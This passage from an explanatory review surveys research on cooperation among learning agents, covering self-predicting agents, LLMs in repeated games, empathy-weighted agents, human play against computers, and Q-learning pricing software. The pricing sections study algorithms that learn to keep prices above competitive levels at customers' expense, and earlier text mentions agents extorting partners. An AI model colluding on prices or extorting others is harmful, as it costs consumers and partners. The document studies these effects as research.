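The experiment is also limited to one game and small networks, and its fixed strategies respond only to the previous round. In the test of mutual extortion, which was run five times, pairs of A2C extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. This test shows the predictive method's clearest advantage over the reward-driven A2C, but the two methods differ in many ways, so it is only weak evidence that prediction made the difference.

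### Agents that predict themselves

A network that predicts its own agent's moves could support cooperation in a different way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory of idealised agents that predict themselves along with everything else. The theory also inspired PPI.

An ordinary model-based agent predicts how the world will respond to each action, but treats its own choice as coming from outside that world. The agents in this theory are "embedded", meaning they regard themselves as part of the world. An embedded agent considers many possible universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. When the agent acts, it learns about which universe it is in, just as it does when it observes. Its own choice can therefore be evidence about its partner.

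An agent can reasonably use its own choice to predict its partner's when the two are alike. Two AI systems built from the same base model will often make similar choices, and so may two systems that have separately found the same solution to a problem.

Suppose the agent plays a single round with a partner that makes the same choice as the agent with probability *p*. On the payoffs used so far, its prospects are as follows:

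| Agent's choice | Payoff if the partner chooses the same | Payoff if the partner chooses differently | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 | 2*p* − 1 |
| Defect | 0 | 2 | 2 − 2*p* |

If the choices match with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* − 1 and defecting is worth 2 − 2*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is greater than three quarters. If the choices match 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. If they match 60% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting 0.8. With an exact copy, the choices always match, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0.

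Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by how much information an agent's policy carries about its environment, including any partners in it. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma where each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the measure ranges from 0 bits for unrelated choices to 1 bit for an exact copy. A match probability of three quarters corresponds to about 0.19 bits, so a fairly loose resemblance can be enough for cooperation. An agent whose beliefs contain no link between its policy and its environment provably behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent, and defects in the one-round game.

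### The objection from causal decision theory

According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action only by what it causes. In the prisoner's dilemma the players choose at the same moment, so neither choice can affect the other, and defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does. Cooperating may be good evidence of what the partner is doing, but it does not influence the partner. A causal theorist would therefore object that the table above lets the partner's behaviour depend on the agent's choice.

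Embedded agents instead follow evidential decision theory, choosing the action that would lead them to expect the highest payoff if they learned they had taken it. The causal argument for defecting assumes that an agent's choice could change while its partner's stayed the same. That cannot happen if the two are exact copies in the same situation, so neither can get the payoff of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. Either both cooperate and get 1 each, or both defect and get 0.

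A causal theorist can accept all this and still say that an agent does better because it has a cooperative partner, and that its own cooperation did not make the partner cooperative. Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades. Meulemans and colleagues also give two practical reasons for choosing evidential reasoning. It allows new ways to cooperate, and it suits current prediction models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and do not easily represent interventions. These are good reasons to study such agents, but they do not show which theory is correct.

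The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld has argued that an agent can choose evidentially without holding any decision theory, just by doing what has worked well in the past. Such a reward-driven agent compares the average payoffs that have followed its different actions. If it has always played against an exact copy that moved as it did, cooperating has earned 1 and defecting has earned 0, so it cooperates. The comparison is the same whether its choices caused the payoffs or were only correlated with them. The Q-learners that shared one table in Bertrand and colleagues' proof benefited from the same kind of match between the players' moves.

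An agent with a single predictive model can learn to cooperate with its copy only if their moves matched in its experience. Suppose two copies learn by trying random moves, each using its own source of randomness. Each then meets a partner that cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. Cooperating earns 0 on average and defecting earns 1, so both learn to defect, even though they run the same program.

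### Finding out that the partner is a copy

An agent will rarely have proof that its partner is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two identical agents have to discover that they are identical. Each agent starts out believing with probability α that its partner follows the same policy, and with probability 1 − α that the partner's policy was drawn independently from a large pool. All the policies are deterministic. Each agent cares only about its payoff in the current round, so neither has reason to build a reputation.

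An agent loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 points if its partner cooperates. The agent's own cooperation is evidence that the partner is cooperating too if the partner is a copy of it, but not otherwise. The agent therefore cooperates once it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy.

Every round in which both make the same choice is evidence for a copy. Let *m* be the share of policies in the pool that would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the partner is a copy is

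α / (α + (1 − α)*m*)

because a copy was bound to match the agent's defections, while a random partner would have done so only with probability *m*. Suppose that α is 20%, that a tenth of the policies in the pool always defect, and that half of the remaining defectors switch to cooperation in each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection | *m* | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
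| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 31% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 43% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 54% | Cooperate |

Both agents make the same calculation, so both start cooperating in the fourth round. Each later match makes it even more likely that the partner is a copy, and they never go back to defecting. If the partner had been a constant defector, the agent would have lost 1 point in the fourth round, concluded that the partner was not a copy, and defected from then on.

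The outcome depends heavily on the initial belief, α. If α were 5%, the probability of a copy would never rise above about 34%, and the two agents would defect forever even though they are identical. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α with Occam's razor, which favors simpler explanations. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

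This example doesn't fully support an undivided model, because every universe the agents consider consists of one policy for each player, so the division between agents is built in. Meulemans and colleagues also analyse a more general setting without this restriction. An agent in that setting can cooperate under the same condition on α because it falsely believes that its partner is a feature of the environment that copies the agent's current move.

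An undivided model could therefore let an agent cooperate with a copy of itself without representing the copy as an agent. Mistaking the copy for part of the surroundings would matter if someone replaced it with a different program. The agent would have reason to expect the matching moves to stop if it attributed them to a shared program, but not if it attributed them to its surroundings.

### The grain of truth

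The general results depend on a condition called the grain of truth, which requires an agent to give some positive probability to the universe it is actually in. If it does, its predictions become accurate in the long run, even if its partner keeps learning, so the theory doesn't need to assume a stationary environment. The agent's total prediction error over all time also has a limit, which depends on the probability it initially gave the true universe. If that probability was one in a thousand, the limit is about 10 bits.

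The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains a partner that is trying to predict the agent. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might follow. The first agent works out its best response, which may not be on the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's predictions, so the second agent's best response may become a policy that is missing from the first agent's list. The same problem can recur each time a list is corrected.

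A solution needs a set of possible universes that includes agents reasoning about that same set. Meulemans and colleagues start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simple ones. AIXI is not computable, so it does not consider environments that contain another AIXI. The researchers add a universal predictor that the programs in the set can consult, including programs that describe other agents using the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists, but this is still far from a system that anyone could train.

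Even ideal agents that meet the condition may fail to cooperate. They are certain only to approach a state in which each agent acts optimally given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. An agent does not observe the results of actions it never takes, so if it believes that cooperating even once would be disastrous, it will always defect and never find out it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in the general setting, any combination of deterministic policies can be stable in this sense if the agents have suitable beliefs.

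PPI approximates these agents by replacing the enormous set of universes with one small network, and unlimited planning with fifteen simulated rounds. Weis and colleagues show that if the network predicted perfectly, a stable point of PPI's training would also be stable in the theory's sense. For imperfect networks, they prove that training has stable points of a weaker kind, but not that it will reach one or that the agents will cooperate there.

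In principle, a PPI agent could also treat its own move as evidence of what a similar partner will do, because its predictions depend on the move it is considering. The experiment showed no sign of this. The route through extortion explains the cooperation without this inference, and A2C agents learned to cooperate in the same mixed group without predicting their own moves or their partner's.

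## Does knowing more about the partner increase cooperation?

If agents cooperate because they model their partner, they should cooperate more when they know more about it. The other two positions give less reason to expect this. Weis and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating when they received labels for their partners, although the labels may have kept the agents from learning to adapt. Other researchers have told agents who their partner is, told them that it is a machine, or asked them to predict its next move. The results depend on the kind of information and on whether the players' interests conflict.

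### When a prediction changes the best choice

A forecast of the partner's next move is most useful when the best reply depends on that move. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind tests for language models, includes an example from the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. If both choose option J, the model gets 10 points and its partner 7. If both choose F, the model gets 7 and its partner 10. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. The prompt includes the model's own prediction of its partner's choice, and the model must pick the best option given that prediction. If that prediction is J and it is correct, the model earns 10 by choosing J and nothing by choosing F.

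In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, accurately predicting the partner's move gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. To have a reason to cooperate, the player has to predict how each of its choices will affect what the partner does in later rounds.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both kinds of game. GPT-4 did well for itself in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but if the other player defected once, it defected from then on. In the battle of the sexes it failed to take turns, a simple convention that would give each player an average of 8.5 points on the payoffs above. Asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing changed its behaviour. The request adds no information about the partner, so any benefit must come from making better use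 of what the model already has.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested a similar instruction in a game where all the players had the same goal. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

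The task is difficult because agents that reason alike overcorrect together. If the total is 30 too low and all ten agents raise their guesses by 5, the total becomes 20 too high. If they then all lower their guesses by 5, the total is 30 too low again. The agents need to react differently from one another. For example, some could keep their guesses while others adjust.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with an occupation, personality and values. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. This instruction made the groups more stable, in the sense that the current guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error. More groups also developed lasting differences between their members. But the success rate did not differ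 significantly between the three conditions.

A further analysis suggested that the instruction might improve success indirectly, by getting agents to contribute complementary information, but the estimate narrowly missed significance. With three other capable models, groups given personas, with or without the instruction, succeeded more often than groups given only the rules, so some of the gain may come from the personas. One of these models, Qwen3, sometimes reasoned in endless loops, including some in which agents tried to model one another's thinking. An instruction to consider others can thus make coordination harder if agents have no way to stop reasoning.

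The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently. The difference between the games doesn't depend on the model, though, because a better forecast can help players who want to coordinate but doesn't give a selfish player a reason to give up a gain from defecting.

### Prediction without concern

An agent might instead cooperate because it cares about its partner's payoff. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) varied an agent's prediction of its partner separately from its concern for the partner's payoff. Their agents are based on active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty.

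The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. Leaving aside a bonus for gaining information, an agent rates each action by

(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

Here λ is the empathy weight. An agent with λ at 0 is selfish, and one with λ at 1 considers only its partner.

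Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating costs the agent 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the average cost is 1 + *q*. It also gives the partner 3 extra points if the partner cooperates and 4 if it defects, or 4 − *q* on average. Weighting the cost and the benefit gives the overall advantage of cooperating:

5λ − 1 − *q*

If λ is 0, this is negative for every *q*, so a selfish agent that considers only the current round should defect, however well it predicts its partner.

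In the main comparison, pairs of identical agents played for 100 rounds, with 25 repetitions. Some agents learned a detailed model of their partner, including how readily it cooperated, how strongly it reciprocated and how much it cared about others. The rest used a simpler prediction rule.

| Agents | λ | Learned model of partner | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0 | No | 0% | 100% |
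| Prediction only | 0 | Yes | 0% | 96% |
| Empathic | 0.6 | Yes | 95% | 0% |

Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a partner and caring about it are separate abilities, and that prediction alone does not produce cooperation. The formula already implies this conclusion for agents that plan one round ahead, but it doesn't follow for agents that plan further ahead.

Suppose a selfish agent correctly predicts that its partner will play tit-for-tat. If the partner is about to cooperate, cooperating now and defecting in the next round earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting in both earns 5 + 1 = 6. If the agent makes a new two-round plan each round, it keeps putting off the defection and so always cooperates.

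The planning experiments support this point, although their agents had some concern for their partner. With an empathy weight (λ) of 0.3, an agent cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner in 47% of rounds when it planned one round ahead, and in 95% when it planned two. But when the partner had the same empathy weight and planned only one round ahead, mutual cooperation fell from 19.5% to 14.1% if the agent planned three rounds ahead instead of one, because the partner hardly responded to the agent's moves.

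A better model of the partner also affected one-round planners with moderate concern. The table shows mutual cooperation between agents with equal empathy weights.

| λ | Simpler prediction | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The formula suggests that these gains came, oddly, from agents learning how often their partner defected. An agent needs a λ above 0.4 to cooperate with a partner that is sure to cooperate, but only above 0.2 with one that is sure to defect, because defecting gains it less against a defector. The simpler rule put the partner's chance of cooperating at 88% or higher, so agents that learned how often their partner really defected needed a lower λ to cooperate. The bonus for gaining information, which only the learning agents received, may also have contributed. When the partner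 had a λ of 0.7 and so almost always cooperated, learning added at most 6 percentage points.

The exact thresholds are uncertain because Albarracin and colleagues report mutual cooperation of 49% in one analysis and 1.8% in another for what appears to be the same pairing of agents, with weights of 0.2 and 0.7 and no learned model.

Concern also left the agents open to exploitation. With λ at 0.6, an agent cooperated in at least 97% of rounds against every fixed strategy. It predicted a constant defector's moves almost perfectly but earned nothing, while the defector earned 5 points a round. What the agent learned about its partner did not change λ.

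Kleiman-Weiner's Reciprocator avoids this problem by giving less weight to a partner's payoff when the partner seems selfish. Albarracin and colleagues propose a similar change to their own agents, making the empathy weight depend on what the agent infers about its partner.

### Knowing who the partner is

An agent that can recognise its partners can treat them differently, for example by punishing those that have exploited it. But *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) found that the ability to recognise partners can reduce cooperation.

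Son and colleagues trained groups of 32 reward-driven agents, each with its own neural networks. In every round, each agent picked one of the other 31 and played a prisoner's dilemma with it, so popular agents played several games in a round. Before playing, an agent saw its partner's last one, five or ten moves, which the partner may have made against others. In half of the settings it also saw a number identifying the partner. They ran each setting 20 times, for 200,000 rounds.

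Without the identifying numbers, final mutual cooperation did not differ significantly between history lengths. When agents had the numbers but only one past move, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% of games early in training, then fell to below 30% by the end. When they had the numbers and five or ten past moves, it ended above 50%, not significantly different from the groups without numbers.

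Son and colleagues attribute the drop to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Other agents avoid choosing a known defector, so it plays mainly with the partner it picks and only needs to learn to defect against that one agent. Agents often choose a cooperator, so it may face several defectors in a round. If it treats each partner separately, it has to learn to retaliate against each of them.

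The numbers also let an agent distinguish more situations. An agent that sees only its partner's last move can distinguish two, cooperation and defection. If it also sees which of 31 numbered partners it faces, it can distinguish 62. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to others, but the numbers allow it to learn a different response to each partner. Agents depend less on the numbers when they see longer histories, which are a better guide to a partner's behaviour.

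Seeing more of a partner's past behaviour also slowed the spread of cooperation. Without numbers, mutual cooperation spread within the first 50,000 rounds when agents saw one past move, but took about 100,000 to reach its highest level when they saw five or ten. A defector that sees one cooperative move cannot tell whether the partner always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat. With a longer record, it can pick out the unconditional cooperators, because tit-for-tat players have usually defected at some point. Defectors therefore take longer to run out of partners they can exploit.

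The explanation fits the finding that a few agents attracted more of the games when the numbers were visible. However, each agent used the numbers both to choose a partner and to decide how to play, so the experiment cannot show which use reduced cooperation. Giving the numbers to only one of the two networks would separate the effects of the two uses. Son and colleagues also tested the numbers only in groups where agents could choose their partners.

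The result is limited as a test of whether agents need a model that separates agents from non-agents, because every possible partner was an agent. The numbers identified the partner but gave no information about its goals or how it learned. An agent could use numbers on a row of slot machines in the same way.

### People who know they are playing a computer

In the minimal social situation, Sidowski found no increase in cooperation when people were told they had a partner, but Kelley found some. Other experiments tell people what kind of partner they have. Calling it a computer might lead them to treat it as part of their surroundings, but they can also expect a computer to respond to what they do.

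In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, participants played about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated more with a human partner than with a computer. The computer followed a tit-for-tat strategy in 80% of rounds, but participants did not know this. In interviews, some said they thought they could influence a human partner but not the computer, which they believed responded at random.

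With the payoffs from earlier sections, that belief would leave participants worse off, because cooperation is worthwhile with a partner this responsive but not with a random device. But the human partners were other participants and may have behaved differently from the computer, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

People do not always cooperate less with computers than with humans. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* compared play against a human, a computer and a roulette wheel. Participants cooperated about as often with the computer as with the human, and about 40% more often with either than with the roulette wheel. The difference between the computer and the wheel was significant only among participants who played the wheel before the computer. This suggests that people can distinguish a computer from a chance device, but that whether they do depends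 partly on what they have just experienced.

The partner's behaviour also affects cooperation. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, researchers varied the partner's strategy and whether participants believed it was a bot or a human, then estimated the effect of each strategy with the bot or human label held constant. If people cooperated half the time with a partner that moved at random, the estimates imply that they would cooperate about 72% of the time with one that played tit-for-tat, 70% with one that always cooperated and 36% with one that always defected. These differences grew as the games went on.

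In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds of a dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. They knew whether each partner was a human or a language model. They cooperated about as much with models instructed to be fair as with other humans, but less with models that were selfish or that always cooperated. People may have exploited the models that always cooperated, since they had little to lose by defecting against them. But the different kinds of models also sent different messages, so the models' choices may not be the only cause of the differences in cooperation.

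People may cooperate with a computer without regarding it as an agent. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who knew they were playing a computer cooperated 60% of the time, compared with an average of 47% across 130 one-shot experiments by other researchers. The people playing the computer may have cooperated out of habit from dealing with other people, or because they misunderstood the payoffs.

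Researchers disagree about how common such misunderstanding is. Wang and colleagues required participants in a public-goods game to pass a quiz before playing, and concluded that no more than 4% misunderstood it. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in one of the two studies got another comprehension question wrong. They also see signs of confusion in how people contributed when their groupmates were computers.

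The evidence that people cooperate to influence others is stronger when the others can see what they do. In *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017) told some participants that their groupmates would learn about their behaviour, and initial cooperation rose from 17% to 50%. The experiment prevented participants from learning as they played, so the increase cannot be a habit learned from earlier payoffs. Many participants still played as if they did not understand the game, but at least some appear to have anticipated how others would respond.

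This supports the claim that modelling a partner can increase cooperation. However, participants already knew that they were playing with people, and the change was in whether those people could respond to the participants' behaviour.

### What a decisive test would vary

A decisive test would separate the effect of knowing that a partner responds from the effect of knowing that it is an agent. A learner could play a repeated dilemma against tit-for-tat and against a recording of tit-for-tat's moves from an earlier game. Both partners would cooperate equally often, but only tit-for-tat would respond to the learner's choices. The experimenters would describe the partner as an agent with goals in half of the games and as a mechanical device in the other half.

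If the description affects cooperation only by changing what the agent expects its partner to do, it should have no effect once the agent has an accurate forecast of how the partner will respond to each choice. If agents with the same forecast still cooperate more with a partner described as an agent, the description must have some other effect, such as increasing their concern for the partner. Experimenters could check this by setting the weight on the partner's payoff themselves, as Albarracin and colleagues did.

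Experimenters would also need to vary how far ahead the agent plans. A selfish agent that plans only one round ahead defects whatever it knows, so a null result there would be little evidence about the value of a partner model. With longer plans, they could first give the agent its partner's identity and past moves, then the partner's goals and learning rule. Partners that keep learning would be especially informative, because a forecast based only on their current policy soon becomes outdated.

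Experimenters should also give the same information to agents in a coordination game, where it can help without creating a chance to exploit anyone. In the dilemma, they would have to report each player's payoff separately, because one player can extort the other even when their total payoff is high, as M-FOS did against a naive learner.

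## Does cooperation survive a change of partner?

An agent that has learned to cooperate may have learned something general, such as returning favours, or only a habit that suits its training partner. Its score with that partner can be the same either way. Testing agents from separate training runs with each other, called re-matching, can show which it learned. The most thorough re-matching tests come from research on software that sets prices.

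### Two firms that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm's share of the customers is

*q*₁ = e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

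The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. A firm's profit is its share times the difference between its price and its cost. This gives the following profits:

| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The firms' combined profit is highest when both charge 1.925, the monopoly price. But if one charges that, the other earns the most by charging about 1.66. The competitive price, about 1.473, is the only price at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high, at their customers' expense.

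Each firm used Q-learning with its own table of values. It chose among 15 prices and could see both firms' last prices, which made 225 possible situations. The firms' representation was of the second grade, because each treated its partner's price like any other observation. They explored widely at first and gradually less. They couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to collude, but their prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one.

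Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in defining collusion as firms using rewards and punishments to give each other a reason to keep prices high. High prices alone do not meet this definition, because firms might also charge them after failing to learn that undercutting is profitable. In earlier simulations by other researchers, even programs with no memory, which cannot punish anyone, kept prices high.

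To test whether trained firms punish undercutting, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. The other firm cut its price too, and then both prices gradually returned to their earlier level. The researchers concluded that the firms had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperation. If so, two reward-driven learners with no model of each other had learned something like tit-for-tat.

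### Looking for the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of firms in the same market for 2 million rounds each, then fixed every firm's policy by switching off learning and exploration. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67, or a price of about 1.78.

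A forced price cut had the same effect as in the original study. The partner's price fell in 1,013 of the pairs, and in 1,006 both firms returned to their earlier behavior. But a forced price rise had almost the same effect. When one firm jumped to the monopoly price, its partner cut its price in 960 pairs, and then prices again returned to normal. It would be odd to sustain collusion by treating an offer of higher prices like an attempt to steal customers, although a firm could in principle punish every departure from the usual price.

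The firms also did badly against a partner that did punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with a grim-trigger program, which started at a cooperative price and abandoned that price permanently if the firm undercut it. Within four rounds, 77% of the trained firms had undercut the program, and they never returned to cooperation.

The return to high prices has a simpler explanation. When both policies are fixed, the firms' last prices determine their next ones. There are 225 combinations of prices, so the prices must eventually settle at one combination or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of firms, all 225 combinations led to the same end point, so these firms would return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Training made a return more likely and faster, since pairs with random tables returned after only 70% of disturbances and took almost three times as long.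 But a quick return doesn't show that either firm was reacting to being undercut.

The table was also large enough to contain a punishment rule. The researchers filled one in by hand with a rule that set the competitive price if the partner's last price was below a threshold and a cooperative price otherwise. This rule punished an undercutting partner for exactly as long as the undercutting lasted.

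When they then re-matched firms from different runs in 2,000 random pairings, the average fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. It was about as low (0.138) when both firms came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so disagreement over price did not explain the drop. Each firm's policy depended on its old partner's responses to bring prices back up, and a new partner responded differently.

Two earlier studies also found that collusion weakened when firms changed partners. Calvano and colleagues re-matched their firms but let them keep learning. The firms' share of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) switched learning off, as the later audit did, and the re-matched firms returned to roughly competitive prices. They blamed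 overfitting, meaning each firm had adapted to peculiarities of its training partner that other partners did not share.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that, in some versions of the market, high prices survived re-matching if each firm could see only its own last price and not its partner's. With less to react to, the firms had to learn simpler patterns, which were less specific to one partner. This is some evidence against the view that cooperation needs more information about the partner. However, a firm with a fixed policy that cannot see its partner's price cannot respond when that partner undercuts it.

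### Deterred, or never tried?

If punishment sustains high prices, a firm must lose by deviating from them. In the first of two checks, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated what a firm would earn if it undercut its partner for one round and then went back to its usual policy. On average it would gain 0.035 at once and lose 0.208 later, after discounting. The undercut would be unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so the partner's response would discourage this deviation.

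Then they worked out the best plan against each partner. Since the partner's policy was fixed, they could do this exactly by calculating the value of every price in each of the 225 situations. The best plan earned 17.5% more on average than the firm's own policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were already playing a best response to their partner, and both firms were doing so in only one pair.

Q-learning explains how firms could miss these gains. A firm updates only the value of the price it has just charged, in the situation it was in. As exploration fades, a pair of firms keeps returning to a few familiar situations, and the values for all the others come from a few old trials or are still the table's initial values. To find a profitable plan, a firm would have to undercut its partner and then choose well in the unfamiliar situations that followed. If it chooses badly after undercutting,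 the undercutting looks like a mistake.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore conclude that prices stayed high because the firms never tried the deviations that would have been profitable. This explanation also fits what happened when firms could choose from 200 prices instead of 15, which spread the same amount of exploration over more situations. The average fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

"Never tried" applies only to the profitable plans, not to the simple one-round undercut, which the partner's response does make unprofitable. More training also seems to make the best plan less profitable. It gained 10.4% instead of 17.5% in five pairs that trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study. The audit covers only Q-learners with small tables in one simulated market.

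The collapse after re-matching also doesn't show that the firms needed a model of their partner, because the audit included no firms with one for comparison. The handwritten rule suggests that they could have cooperated with new partners without such a model. Two firms that followed the rule, with the same threshold and a high starting price, would cooperate from their first meeting, although each would know only the other's last price. The firms had no reason to learn such a rule in training, because each met only one partner.

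### High prices and collusion

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that firms can become locked into high prices without ever punishing each other. Each firm in this proof has its own table, whereas the two players share one in Bertrand and colleagues' proof for the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose every value in both tables starts at zero, and both firms happen to charge the high price in every round of exploration. That price brings in profit, so its value rises. The value of undercutting stays at zero because neither firm has tried it. When exploration ends, each firm chooses the price with the highest value, so both charge the high price forever.

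The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance events during exploration determine which price the firms end up with. The longer they explore, the less likely they are to charge the same price throughout, so this argument shows that lock-in is possible but not that it is common. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that would make the firms play grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. Q-learning could therefore produce real punishment, even though the audit didn't find any.

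Some economists call high prices "genuine" collusion if punishment sustains them, and "spurious" collusion if the firms have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Customers pay the same price either way, but the difference affects whether cooperation survives a change of partner. A firm that has learned to punish undercutting can do so with its next partner, whereas a firm that just hasn't discovered that undercutting is profitable has learned nothing it can use with a new one.

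High prices can also arise when neither explanation applies. In Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues' *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), one seller commits to an algorithm that guarantees it will do about as well, in the long run, as if it had always charged the best fixed price. The second seller then looks for a pricing policy that earns it the most against this algorithm. Prices end up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller ignores the first one's prices and so cannot threaten it. Both sellers benefit, and in some cases neither could gain by switching to another algorithm.

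The partner's algorithm can also affect whether prices stay high. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested algorithms that learn only how much profit their own prices have earned. Most converged to competitive prices. Prices stayed high only when all the sellers ran the same version of certain algorithms, and fell quickly when sellers used different algorithms.

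Training can also prepare agents for a change of partner. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2023), in *Learning to cooperate against ensembles of diverse opponents*, designed agents for populations in which everyone meets many anonymous partners. For each possible move in a given situation, the agent works out how a self-interested partner would best respond to a policy that includes that move. It then works out how much it could earn against that response and adds a share of this amount to its reward.

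In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets only a small bonus for always defecting, because its partner's best response is to defect too. It gets a larger bonus for reciprocating, because its partner's best response is then to cooperate. Perera and colleagues report that their agents learned to reciprocate and could keep cooperating in a mixed population, sometimes doing better than agents that modelled each partner. Their agents need no information about any particular partner, but they assume that partners pursue their own interests. The designers therefore built in a general model of what an agent is.

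### Teammates who have never met

Re-matching can also make cooperation fail between agents that share a goal and so have no reason to let each other down, like the drivers who learned to keep to different sides of the road.

Most research on this problem uses Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen to prepare and deliver soups. A common remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. In fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, researchers train several agents with copies of themselves and save each one at different stages of its training. A new agent then learns to work with all the saved versions, including the clumsy early ones. This prepares it for unfamiliar partners, but only in a kitchen it has trained in. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested such agents in 100 unfamiliar kitchens,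 and the agents scored nothing.

### Why a separate model of the partner might help

A useful household robot would have to work with new people in new kitchens. Suppose there are 10 kitchens and 10 types of partner. An agent would need 100 models to learn every combination, but only 20 if it modeled kitchens and partners separately and combined the models as needed. With 100 of each, the numbers would be 10,000 and 200. Separate models would also let the agent handle combinations it had never seen, for example by applying what it learned about a slow partner in one kitchen to the same partner in another.

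Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes a world model built along these lines, called a teammate-conditioned world model. It extends Dreamer, a method in which an agent learns to predict its environment and then practises inside its own predictions. Dreamer summarises the current situation in a single set of numbers. Leroy-Stone divides this summary into two parts:

*z* = [*z*(environment), *z*(teammate)]

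The model uses the environment part to reconstruct what the agent sees, and the teammate part to predict what the teammate will do next. Training penalizes each prediction by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the teammate's actual move. The penalty is 0.22 if that probability was 0.8, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. A second penalty keeps the teammate part from changing too abruptly from one moment to the next.

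The agent can practise with new partners inside its predictions by keeping the kitchen the same and varying the teammate part. With a real partner, it estimates the teammate part from the partner's actions and adjusts its behaviour.

Leroy-Stone proposes this but reports no experiments. The planned tests include Overcooked with unfamiliar partners. A separate component for teammates is not new, since *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a world model with one. It remains untested whether dividing the summary this way helps an agent work with unfamiliar partners.

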